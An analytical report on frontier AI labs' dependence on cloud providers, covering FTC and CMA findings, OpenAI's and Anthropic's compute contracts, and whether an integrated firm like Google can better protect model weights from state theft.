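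The risks at different hosts also aren't independent, because spies choose their targets. A state that wants the weights will look for the host with the worst guards or the most easily bribed technician. If four hosts each have a 1% risk and the fifth has a 10% risk, the total is about 13.5%, and most of it comes from the fifth. Dropping that host would reduce the lab's risk more than improving the other four. But even a rich attacker can mount only a few top-priority operations a year and may not be able to try every host. An attack discovered at one host would also alert the others.

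The lab's own security team also connects the hosts, because with five hosts it has five sets of machines, contracts and technicians to check. If the extra work raised the risk at each host from 2% to 3%, the total risk across five independent hosts would be about 14%.

A lab can get some of the bargaining power without all of the exposure. It could keep its most sensitive model at one site and use other suppliers for older models, data preparation and experiments that don't need those weights. The supplier with the sensitive model would know that it could lose the rest of the lab's business. The lab could also prepare a second secure site and not put the weights there until it needed to move. That would make a threat to leave believable, but the lab would have to pay for two sets of shielded rooms and vetted staff. Until the move, it could not use the second site for much ordinary work unless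 that work followed the same strict rules.

This trade-off is most severe at SL5, where each additional site is expensive and an attacker needs to breach only one. If the lab already serves a model to millions of people through several clouds, one more host adds relatively little risk.

### What competition authorities found

The FTC staff study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff read internal documents, with information up to September 2024, that the five companies had to hand over. They concluded that the deals could make it harder for the labs to switch cloud companies.

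One reason was the contracts, under which the cloud companies invested billions of dollars and the labs promised to spend much of the money on those companies' services. Some deals included exclusive rights. Under at least one, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Fees for moving large amounts of data out of a cloud could add to the cost of leaving.

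Chips also tied labs to cloud companies. At the time, a lab could use Amazon's or Google's chips only in those companies' clouds, so a lab that left would have had to move its data and rewrite its software for different chips. This has changed now that labs can buy Google's TPUs.

The staff also found that cloud companies were learning a lot about their partners. One could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Companies in at least one partnership exchanged engineers, and several deals gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could learn from its computing needs and use the knowledge to compete with it.

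Encrypting the weights would do little about any of this, because the cloud companies got the information through contracts, meetings and bills. The dependence that the FTC staff described would remain even if no cloud employee could read the weights.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in". The staff were more cautious, listing switching costs as something to watch and saying they had not made a legal or economic analysis. The law firm Troutman (2025) cites a partly dissenting statement by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days after that statement.

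The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships, but under merger law. It had to decide whether the cloud company had gained enough control over the lab for the deal to count as a merger. The lowest level of control that qualifies is "material influence" over the lab's commercial policy.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's UK revenue was no more than £70 million and that the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any UK market, so the case was outside the CMA's powers. It did note that a computing contract can make a lab so dependent that the supplier gains material influence.

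The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Anthropic appeared to have arranged its computing, sales channels and funding to avoid depending on one supplier. Internal documents that the CMA reviewed showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters. A Google spokesperson said in TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* that Anthropic was free to use several cloud companies and did so.

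OpenAI, by contrast, had to get all its computing from Microsoft for years. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft could use this to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI, and that it had restricted OpenAI's ability to work with some companies that used other clouds. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. But the CMA did not think Microsoft controlled OpenAI, which had found other investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. In January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusive right to supply computing. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger, but it added that this did not mean there were no competition concerns.

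Comparing the two labs gives some support to the idea that having several suppliers protects a lab's independence. But the comparison covers only two cases, and the CMA never decided how much influence Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had over the lab. Google's influence might also have looked greater if Anthropic couldn't have fallen back on Amazon's money and machines.

Neither authority is known to have taken further action against these partnerships. The CMA published its full decision in April 2025, and its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page listed no new step as of June 2026. Regulators have paid more attention to the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules for their cloud businesses, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened similar investigations.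 The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but that investigation is about harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

None of the three CMA decisions discusses protecting weights as a reason for a lab to move closer to a cloud company. The FTC staff did not list protection against theft among the partnerships' main terms or the issues to watch, even though the FTC had ordered the companies to explain every strategic reason for their deals. The reasons the staff published were commercial, such as cheaper computing, access to business customers, a share in a successful lab and a chance to learn how to build leading models.

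The authorities removed a good deal of confidential text before publication, and that text could include a security reason. They were investigating competition rather than security, and much of their evidence dates from before the labs began planning for SL4 or SL5. Their findings are good evidence that dependence on cloud companies arose without any need for state-grade security, but we can infer little from them about what that need would add.

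A cloud company might one day defend an exclusive contract by arguing that a second host would make the weights less safe. The argument has some merit, because each additional host is another place where the weights could be stolen. A competition authority would have to consider whether the lab could get similar protection by limiting which models go to which host and keeping the encryption keys itself.

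## What OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and whether security was the reason

The competition authorities mostly studied the labs as they were in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed much larger contracts, together worth about $1.4 trillion according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The companies usually gave a reason when they announced a deal. If security needs were already pushing the labs toward hyperscalers, we should see it in those reasons and in the labs' choice of suppliers.

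### OpenAI: from one supplier to many

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said that more powerful AI would require a lot of money for computing. It wanted to raise that money by licensing technology to Microsoft, because building a product would have distracted it from research. The two companies extended the arrangement in January 2023, and most later changes loosened it.

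| Date | Step | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI starts using Oracle's machines, as an extension of Microsoft's Azure cloud | More capacity |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX announce Stargate, a $500 billion building plan. Microsoft keeps only a right of first refusal on new capacity | American leadership in AI, jobs and national security |
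| March 2025 | OpenAI signs a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave | Reliable computing for stronger models and more users |
| July 2025 | Oracle agrees to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity | More capacity, and jobs |
| October 2025 | OpenAI commits another $250 billion to Azure, and Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring |
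| November 2025 | OpenAI signs a $38 billion, seven-year contract with Amazon | Large amounts of reliable computing |
| April 2026 | Microsoft agrees that OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud | A simpler and more flexible partnership |

Reuters also reported in June 2025 that OpenAI would use Google's cloud, again to get more computing power. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon expanded their contract by $100 billion.

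Two of these announcements mention security. The Stargate partners said the project would help protect the national security of the United States and its allies, but they meant having powerful AI, not protecting its weights from theft. The Amazon announcement said leading AI developers were turning to Amazon for performance, scale and security, which is more relevant but is a supplier's sales pitch. In the same announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about needing massive, reliable computing power.

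Even with Stargate, OpenAI operates data centers on a smaller scale than its suppliers do. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the halls and Oracle installed the machines. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is to build and run another site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI can influence the design of such sites, but other companies' staff work in them.

OpenAI has no public share filing, so outsiders must piece together its commitments. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in commitments, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Azure. Its figures also imply about $138 billion for Amazon. These are face values, and some are upper limits that OpenAI may never reach.

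Microsoft's exclusive right ended at the start of 2025, but OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft that year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relies on a leaked financial statement to put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half of that paid to Microsoft. Some of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for computing.

### Anthropic and the three hyperscalers

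Anthropic had more than one large cloud supplier from early on. Google Cloud announced a partnership with it in February 2023, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and became its primary provider for critical work. Amazon said in its announcement that Anthropic would benefit from the "price, performance, scale, and security" of its cloud. That November, Google said Anthropic was also using several of its security products, including one that helps detect intrusions. Anthropic was already a Google customer, so its use of these products is poor evidence of why it chose Google.

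The reasons became more plainly commercial as the deals grew. When Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, Google said Anthropic chose them for their price, performance and efficiency. A month later Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, in a deal that brought investment from Microsoft and Nvidia and made Claude available to Microsoft's customers.

The current terms are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and in later amendments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments in the November 2 amendment. Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it uses the machines.

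| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

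Under these terms, if Anthropic decided in 2028 that one of these companies could not protect its weights from a state, it could move the weights but would still owe the money, unless the security failure counted as a serious breach of contract. That would depend on what security the supplier had promised. A supplier that promised only ordinary commercial security might not be in breach for failing to stop an intelligence agency.

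According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that these competitors could "gain insight" into its business and put their own computing needs first.

### A rival's data center

In May 2026 Anthropic began making deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The first was for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had trained Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 GPUs (PitchBook, 2026). By October further agreements had raised the maximum total cost to $120.5 billion. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December, after which the cost will be about $3.1 billion a month.

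The main reason seems to have been speed. Anthropic had been urgently looking for computing capacity because it had not expected so much demand for its assistants Claude Code and Cowork, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX earned almost the same amount that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

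Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. So it was willing to pay a lot extra for machines it could use at once.

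The deal is hard to explain on security grounds. SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic and has far less experience of hosting other companies' secrets than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Only some of the hardware can support confidential computing, which would help keep SpaceX out. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in July 2025 that Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Those systems lack confidential computing because they use Grace processors. Most of the other GPUs were Hopper chips, which can support it with a suitable host. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard may not help either, because it doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders, and some of SpaceX's technicians could count as such.

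The initial periods of the SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. This is useful for ordinary capacity because Anthropic can leave when cheaper machines arrive, but SpaceX can also tell Anthropic to leave. When the monthly bill was less than half of what it will be, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A lab would be unwise to put an SL5 enclave in a building on these terms, because constructing and certifying another could take years.

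Anthropic has also turned to smaller companies. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found an $11.6 billion contract with Akamai, best known for delivering web content, and a deal of undisclosed size with CoreWeave. Anthropic has also made a commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, but can drop $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building.

Nscale, a neocloud that launched in 2024, is the most surprising of these suppliers. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* connects the deal with Claude's poor reliability at busy times, which Anthropic had blamed on surging demand. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly payments would be about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Nscale is too new to have a long record of resisting spies, so Anthropic cannot have chosen it for that reason, though a young company could still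 build a very secure site, particularly with one large customer paying for it.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has also started to set up dedicated data centers. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack for sites in Texas and New York, and said it chose Fluidstack because the company could move fast and deliver gigawatts of power. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases and discussed financial support with Google, according to Birmingham Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, a summary of reporting by The Information.

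In August, Anthropic formed a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. They set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Anthropic will be the anchor, or main, tenant, so there may be others. The stated purpose was to meet Anthropic's growing need for capacity.

Anthropic calls the strategy Anthropic Direct in its prospectus. Its partners find land and power and build and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment it wants. Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects Direct to supply a growing share of its computing and to bring "long-term economic advantages". Anthropic can secure buildings early and choose the chips later, once it knows what it needs. It also plans to use the new sites to replace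 expensive short-term capacity. Forlini says another aim is to depend less on competitors.

These are good reasons, but they concern cost, flexibility and bargaining power, not security. Going direct could still improve security. A building designed for one main tenant is a better place for an SL5 enclave than a busy cloud region, because the lab can ask for shielding before construction and decide who logs in to the machines.

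Anthropic still has to deal with the landlord's technicians. If it wants guards and vetting at SL4 or SL5, it has to require them in the lease or provide them itself.

### Why the totals differ

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about half a trillion dollars to almost a trillion, partly because they count different contracts. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion is the sum of two figures in the October prospectus: $417 billion in contracts with various suppliers, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic will receive between 2028 and 2031.

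Forlini says Anthropic signed the $417 billion deal on December 31, 2025, but the figure probably covers contracts signed after that date. Sean dates the Google contract to March 2026 and the Amazon contract to April. December 31 is probably the end of the accounting year.

Two days after the prospectus appeared, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. Adding the SpaceX maximum and the Direct leases to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, so the two estimates probably differ because Forlini's leaves out those contracts. The sum would be too high if the $417 billion already included some of them.

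The October filing left the totals in its table of commitments blank, and the amendments filled them in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the later figures.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, from the October filing | $417 billion in contracts and the later TPU capacity |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts it could identify, including upper limits |
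| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, from the October filing | Probably also SpaceX and Anthropic Direct |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | Purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | The same, updated |

The last figure is the best one to use for Anthropic's total obligations, but it may not include the later TPU capacity, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. If it doesn't, the total is more than $1 trillion.

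About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion may never be paid, because it is in contracts that one side can end or that depend on something else happening first, such as a supplier finding a lender. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. They are very important suppliers, but Anthropic has promised or provisionally agreed to spend more than twice as much under other arrangements.

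### Testing the security explanation

OpenAI went from one main supplier to at least five, and Anthropic has signed with at least eight companies that rent out machines, including a direct competitor and a neocloud that is about two years old. If a need for security had led the labs to rely on hyperscalers, they should have kept their work with a few companies and preferred those with the strongest protection. Both labs also signed large new contracts with hyperscalers, as the security explanation predicts, but a shortage of machines explains these contracts just as well, and it also explains the contracts with other companies.

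None of the announcements described here gives security as the deciding reason for choosing a supplier. The two Amazon announcements come closest, and both list it after scale and performance. Security might have mattered more in private. A lab has good reasons not to say publicly that it trusts Amazon more than SpaceX, especially when it needs machines from both. Security could also have been a minimum requirement for every supplier, which would have narrowed the choice without deciding it.

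The contracts also show where a lab buys capacity but not where it keeps its most valuable weights. Anthropic might run older models at Colossus and keep unreleased ones in a few places it trusts more, which its software for dividing work among suppliers would allow. If so, it could strongly prefer one supplier for sensitive work even though it buys from many.

A more basic problem is that neither lab has reached SL4. Their record is fairly strong evidence that they put capacity, speed and price first when they are aiming for lower levels of security and badly need capacity. It doesn't show what they would do if a government or their own policies required them to protect a model against the most capable states. They might then move that model to a hyperscaler and leave everything else where it is.

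### Who guarantees the rent

Leasing a site gives Anthropic more control over the machines, but some of the same large companies act as guarantors and lenders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will not own, and Anthropic leases TPU capacity under that arrangement. The article also says that Google backs a $35 billion loan for Anthropic's chips. This is probably the $34.5 billion loan that Epoch AI describes, and if so, its main backer is Broadcom, not Google.

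Unless there is a default, these guarantors have little say over an existing site, but they have more influence over the next one. If lenders won't finance a building without Google's guarantee, Google can block the financing by declining to give one, and it presumably prefers to support buildings full of its own TPUs. This would limit Anthropic's choice of chips and their security features, even if no Google employee had access to the weights.

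Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for equipment. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At 9% a year, $10 billion of rent paid this way would grow to about $15.6 billion if left unpaid for five years. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, which would bring the same debt to about $19 billion. If Anthropic used these notes heavily, it would owe more to the company that supplies its TPU racks while trying to depend less on suppliers.

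Amazon and Google have also offered Anthropic further financing. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google will provide up to $20 billion, subject partly to revenue targets. The Amazon money in particular gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding its use of Amazon's computing capacity. But the two companies' shares in Anthropic carry no votes on ordinary matters, so neither company can use its shares to choose Anthropic's suppliers.

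Anthropic may soon need less of this help. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) completed a public sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion, although existing shareholders accounted for a small part of the planned sale. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together these would cover about half of the $451.6 billion in commitments it expects to incur before the end of 2030, and revenue would have to cover much of the rest. With this money, Anthropic could pay its rent in cash instead of notes and should find it easier to lease buildings on its own credit. The guarantees on existing loans will probably last until the loans are repaid or replaced.

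A stronger balance sheet would do less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales. Anthropic made 47% of its sales through its cloud partners in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Some of those customers might follow Anthropic if it stopped selling through the cloud companies, but others want Amazon to run the model for them. To retain the second group, Anthropic has to keep putting copies of its weights on Amazon's machines, however many data centers it leases itself.

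## Whether owning the whole stack gives a lasting security advantage

Google can sell its Gemini models without putting the weights on another company's machines. It designs the chips, owns the data centers and employs the people who run them. If this made Gemini much harder to steal than Claude or GPT, security could give Google a lead that the independent labs would never close. Four conditions would have to hold:

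- An integrated firm such as Google is more secure in practice.
- The labs cannot buy the same protection.
- Customers or governments reward the difference.
- The difference lasts.

The argument holds only if all four are true. Google would gain little from better security if nobody paid for it, and the gain would be brief if OpenAI could buy the same protection a year later.

### The case for a single owner

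A firm that owns the whole stack does not have to guard against an outside host. When Anthropic rents machines from Amazon, it has to decide how far to trust Amazon's technicians, check attestations that Amazon's own hardware may sign, and negotiate for stronger protections. Google can settle these matters internally. If someone finds a flaw in a TPU's firmware, the engineers who can fix it, the staff who run the machines and the team that owns the weights can work on it together without a contract.

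Google has also had a long time to learn from state attackers. In 2009, a hacking campaign called Operation Aurora targeted more than two dozen companies, including Google. Google then rebuilt its login system, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyberattacks.

After you log in to a website, the site recognizes you by a token, a short piece of data that it signed. If the site checks only the signature, anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for any user. Google now relies as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token would have a valid signature but no entry in the database, so Google would reject it. Google also replaces its signing keys automatically where it can.

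Having no outside host is a benefit of owning the whole stack. The better login system came from experience instead, so a company with similar chips and buildings but worse security habits could be much easier to break into.

### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft also owns data centers, designs AI chips and develops models. In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China, began using a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

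Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It had no automatic replacement ready and no alarm for old keys, so this one still worked two years later. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. In March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

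Relying on one company's systems made this failure much bigger. A single key, together with the second flaw, gave access to almost any account on Microsoft's email service worldwide. If an integrated firm used one login system for its chip designers, data centers and model developers, a similar theft could expose all three.

Microsoft also failed to notice the intruders. The State Department detected them with an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft provided only to premium customers. When a lab rents machines, its security team and the cloud company's may each catch what the other misses. Google's cloud customers might notice trouble in their own accounts, but they cannot monitor the Gemini weights.

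The board found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. Amazon's system signs each request, and the signature authorizes only one action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. Oracle does not design AI accelerators or train leading models, so a company can have better login security than Microsoft had without owning the whole stack. But the board learned about these rival systems largely from meetings with the companies, and it was studying logins, not the protection of model weights.

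Microsoft started a repair program, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort by April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, or $7.8 billion at an assumed $250,000 per engineer per year. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have met their target, three that are close and 12 with significant progress. Even by Microsoft's own assessment, the repairs were far from finished after more than two and a half years.

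No independent lab could easily spend so much on security. But a young lab also does not have decades of old software to repair, or an email service with hundreds of millions of users to keep running during the repairs.

### The engineer who copied Google's chip secrets

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPUs, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this time, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

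Ding uploaded the files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to a personal computer. Google owned both the network and the cloud but did not stop him from taking the files.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly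 $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

So the case is not an example of a state operation, which makes it more worrying for Google. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop insiders. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called this theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and a state could recruit a much more careful insider.

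The theft is weaker evidence that an insider could have taken Gemini's weights. Engineers need design documents for their daily work, and 2,000 pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times as large, and far fewer people need to copy it. Google may also have tightened its controls since 2023.

The case does show a drawback of integration: a thief can find more kinds of secrets in one company. An engineer at an independent lab would not normally have access to a chip maker's designs. Reuters reports that some of the stolen blueprints were for chips meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

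### What the companies publish about their security

If integration made strong security cheap, we might expect Google to promise more of it than the labs do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026 version) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability a model might reach. Google bases these levels on RAND's and adds one of its own, 2+, which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response.

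| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and similar weapons | Level 2+ if the model could help groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm | About SL4, recommended to the industry, if the model can stand in for rare experts | Its own High and Critical standards |
| Faster AI research | SL3 for a substantial speed-up, SL4 for full automation of a research team's work | About SL4, recommended to the industry, for automation or a dramatic speed-up | Its own High and Critical standards |
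| How rivals' behavior matters | Google may accept its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models | Anthropic does not commit to the industry recommendations alone | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

For AI research, Google asks for SL4 later than Anthropic does. It recommends SL5 for none of these abilities. The thresholds are not identical, however, so the table does not show that Google would protect the same model less well. Google also says the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 together.

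Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps hackers, but it expects defenders to use AI too and thinks higher security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. It also argues that the groups who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Here Google overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could steal the model and publish it.

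Google owns the whole stack and still thinks strong security substantially harms innovation. Much of that harm probably comes from isolated networks, restricted access and signed code, which slow a company's research regardless of who owns the chips.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on one of Google's newest models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. If that is right, Google's recommendation of SL3 does not yet apply to Argon, and its framework would recommend at most SL2+.

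These are minimums, and Google says its security may commonly exceed them. Google also follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the detailed benchmarks, so Google and a lab could both claim SL3 with quite different measures.

Outside reviewers have mostly judged the policy documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organization METR, covers earlier policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. It notes intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which falls well short of an inspection. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of Google's latest version, welcomes level 2+ but criticizes the thin section on governance and the reliance on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

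A framework cannot show whether an engineer could copy the weights. To find out, an inspector would need to examine the access records, test the security controls and attempt a theft. The leaked estimates that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 did not cover Google, so they don't show which company is ahead. Anthropic has said that no other leading developer is protected against the strongest attackers either, but it has an interest in that conclusion and only partial knowledge of its rivals' security.

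Google probably has better everyday security than either lab, given its size and what it has learned since 2009. The public evidence does not show that it has reached SL4, let alone SL5.

### Google's chips in other companies' buildings

Google also sells part of its supposed advantage to one of its main competitors. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. These are in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents from Google's cloud.

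"Directly" here means that Google sells complete systems to separate companies, which run data centers for customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic does not rent these chips through Google's cloud. Kan and colleagues estimate the price at about $35 billion per gigawatt and undelivered orders at more than $150 billion, which would be a little over 4 gigawatts. They also predicted that Google would never again have one of the best models. The release of Gemini 4 has made that forecast look wrong, but the sales estimates do not depend on it.

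A chip buyer gets whatever security is built into the silicon, but doesn't automatically get the firmware's source code, the key that signs updates or access to the engineers who know where the weak points are. Sales contract terms on these points matter more for security than the number of chips.

| Part of Google's protection | How a lab could get something similar |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Buy TPUs, or use Nvidia's equivalents |
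| Control of firmware updates | Design its own chip, or persuade the chip maker to share control |
| A guarded building and vetted staff | Lease or build a site and hire the staff |
| Engineers with experience of state attackers | Hire them |
| A view of attacks across a huge number of users | Share information with other companies and the government, though this would give only part of the picture |

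Control of the firmware is the hardest of these to buy, and a lab that uses TPUs has to trust Google with it.

Google could also keep its best security features for Gemini and sell rivals a weaker chip, but that would protect a smaller business and could drive customers of a larger one to Nvidia. Kan and colleagues estimate that Gemini was bringing in revenue of about $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. They expect Google Cloud to have more than $73 billion a year in revenue from outside AI customers by the end of 2027, and another $120 billion in TPU sales. Comparing revenue understates Gemini's value, because Gemini also supports products such as Google's search engine.

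Google could get around this by using each new feature itself before selling it to everyone, as it did with confidential computing on its TPUs. A lab would then be a year or two behind on each feature, which is a real but limited disadvantage.

Selling TPUs also changes the risk to Google. A foreign agency that wants to take one apart can now try to get it from other companies' data centers, where security may be weaker than Google's. If the agency finds a flaw in the design, it might be able to use the flaw against Gemini as well. But more customers will also test the chips, and some may find the flaw first.

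### Who would reward better security

The labs' own purchases suggest that weak security does not necessarily drive customers away. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on Microsoft, one of the worst official assessments of a cloud company's security. OpenAI still committed another $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud in October 2025, and Anthropic committed $30 billion a month later, although both labs have extremely valuable secrets to protect. Both deals had other attractions, and Microsoft had begun fixing its security by then.

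Governments reward security when they buy for themselves, since only approved companies can host classified work. But Oracle is one of those companies, so this does not necessarily reward a company for making its own chips and models.

Customers can't favor the more secure company unless they can tell which one it is. The board recommended that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, check every year which login protections the big cloud companies were using, and publish the results. A similar list of how companies protect model weights would make it much easier to compare Google with Anthropic. An insurer would need something like it before offering the safer company a discount.

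A government could create a much larger reward by requiring SL4 for the most dangerous models. Suppose Google could reach SL4 in year G, its rivals in year L, and the rule took effect in year R. Google would then be the only company allowed to run such models for:

L − (the later of G and R)

If the result is negative, Google gets no exclusive period. Suppose Google could be ready in 2028 and the labs in 2030:

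| Rule takes effect | Google's exclusive period |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Two years, after a year in which nobody may run such a model |
| 2029 | One year |
| 2031 | None |

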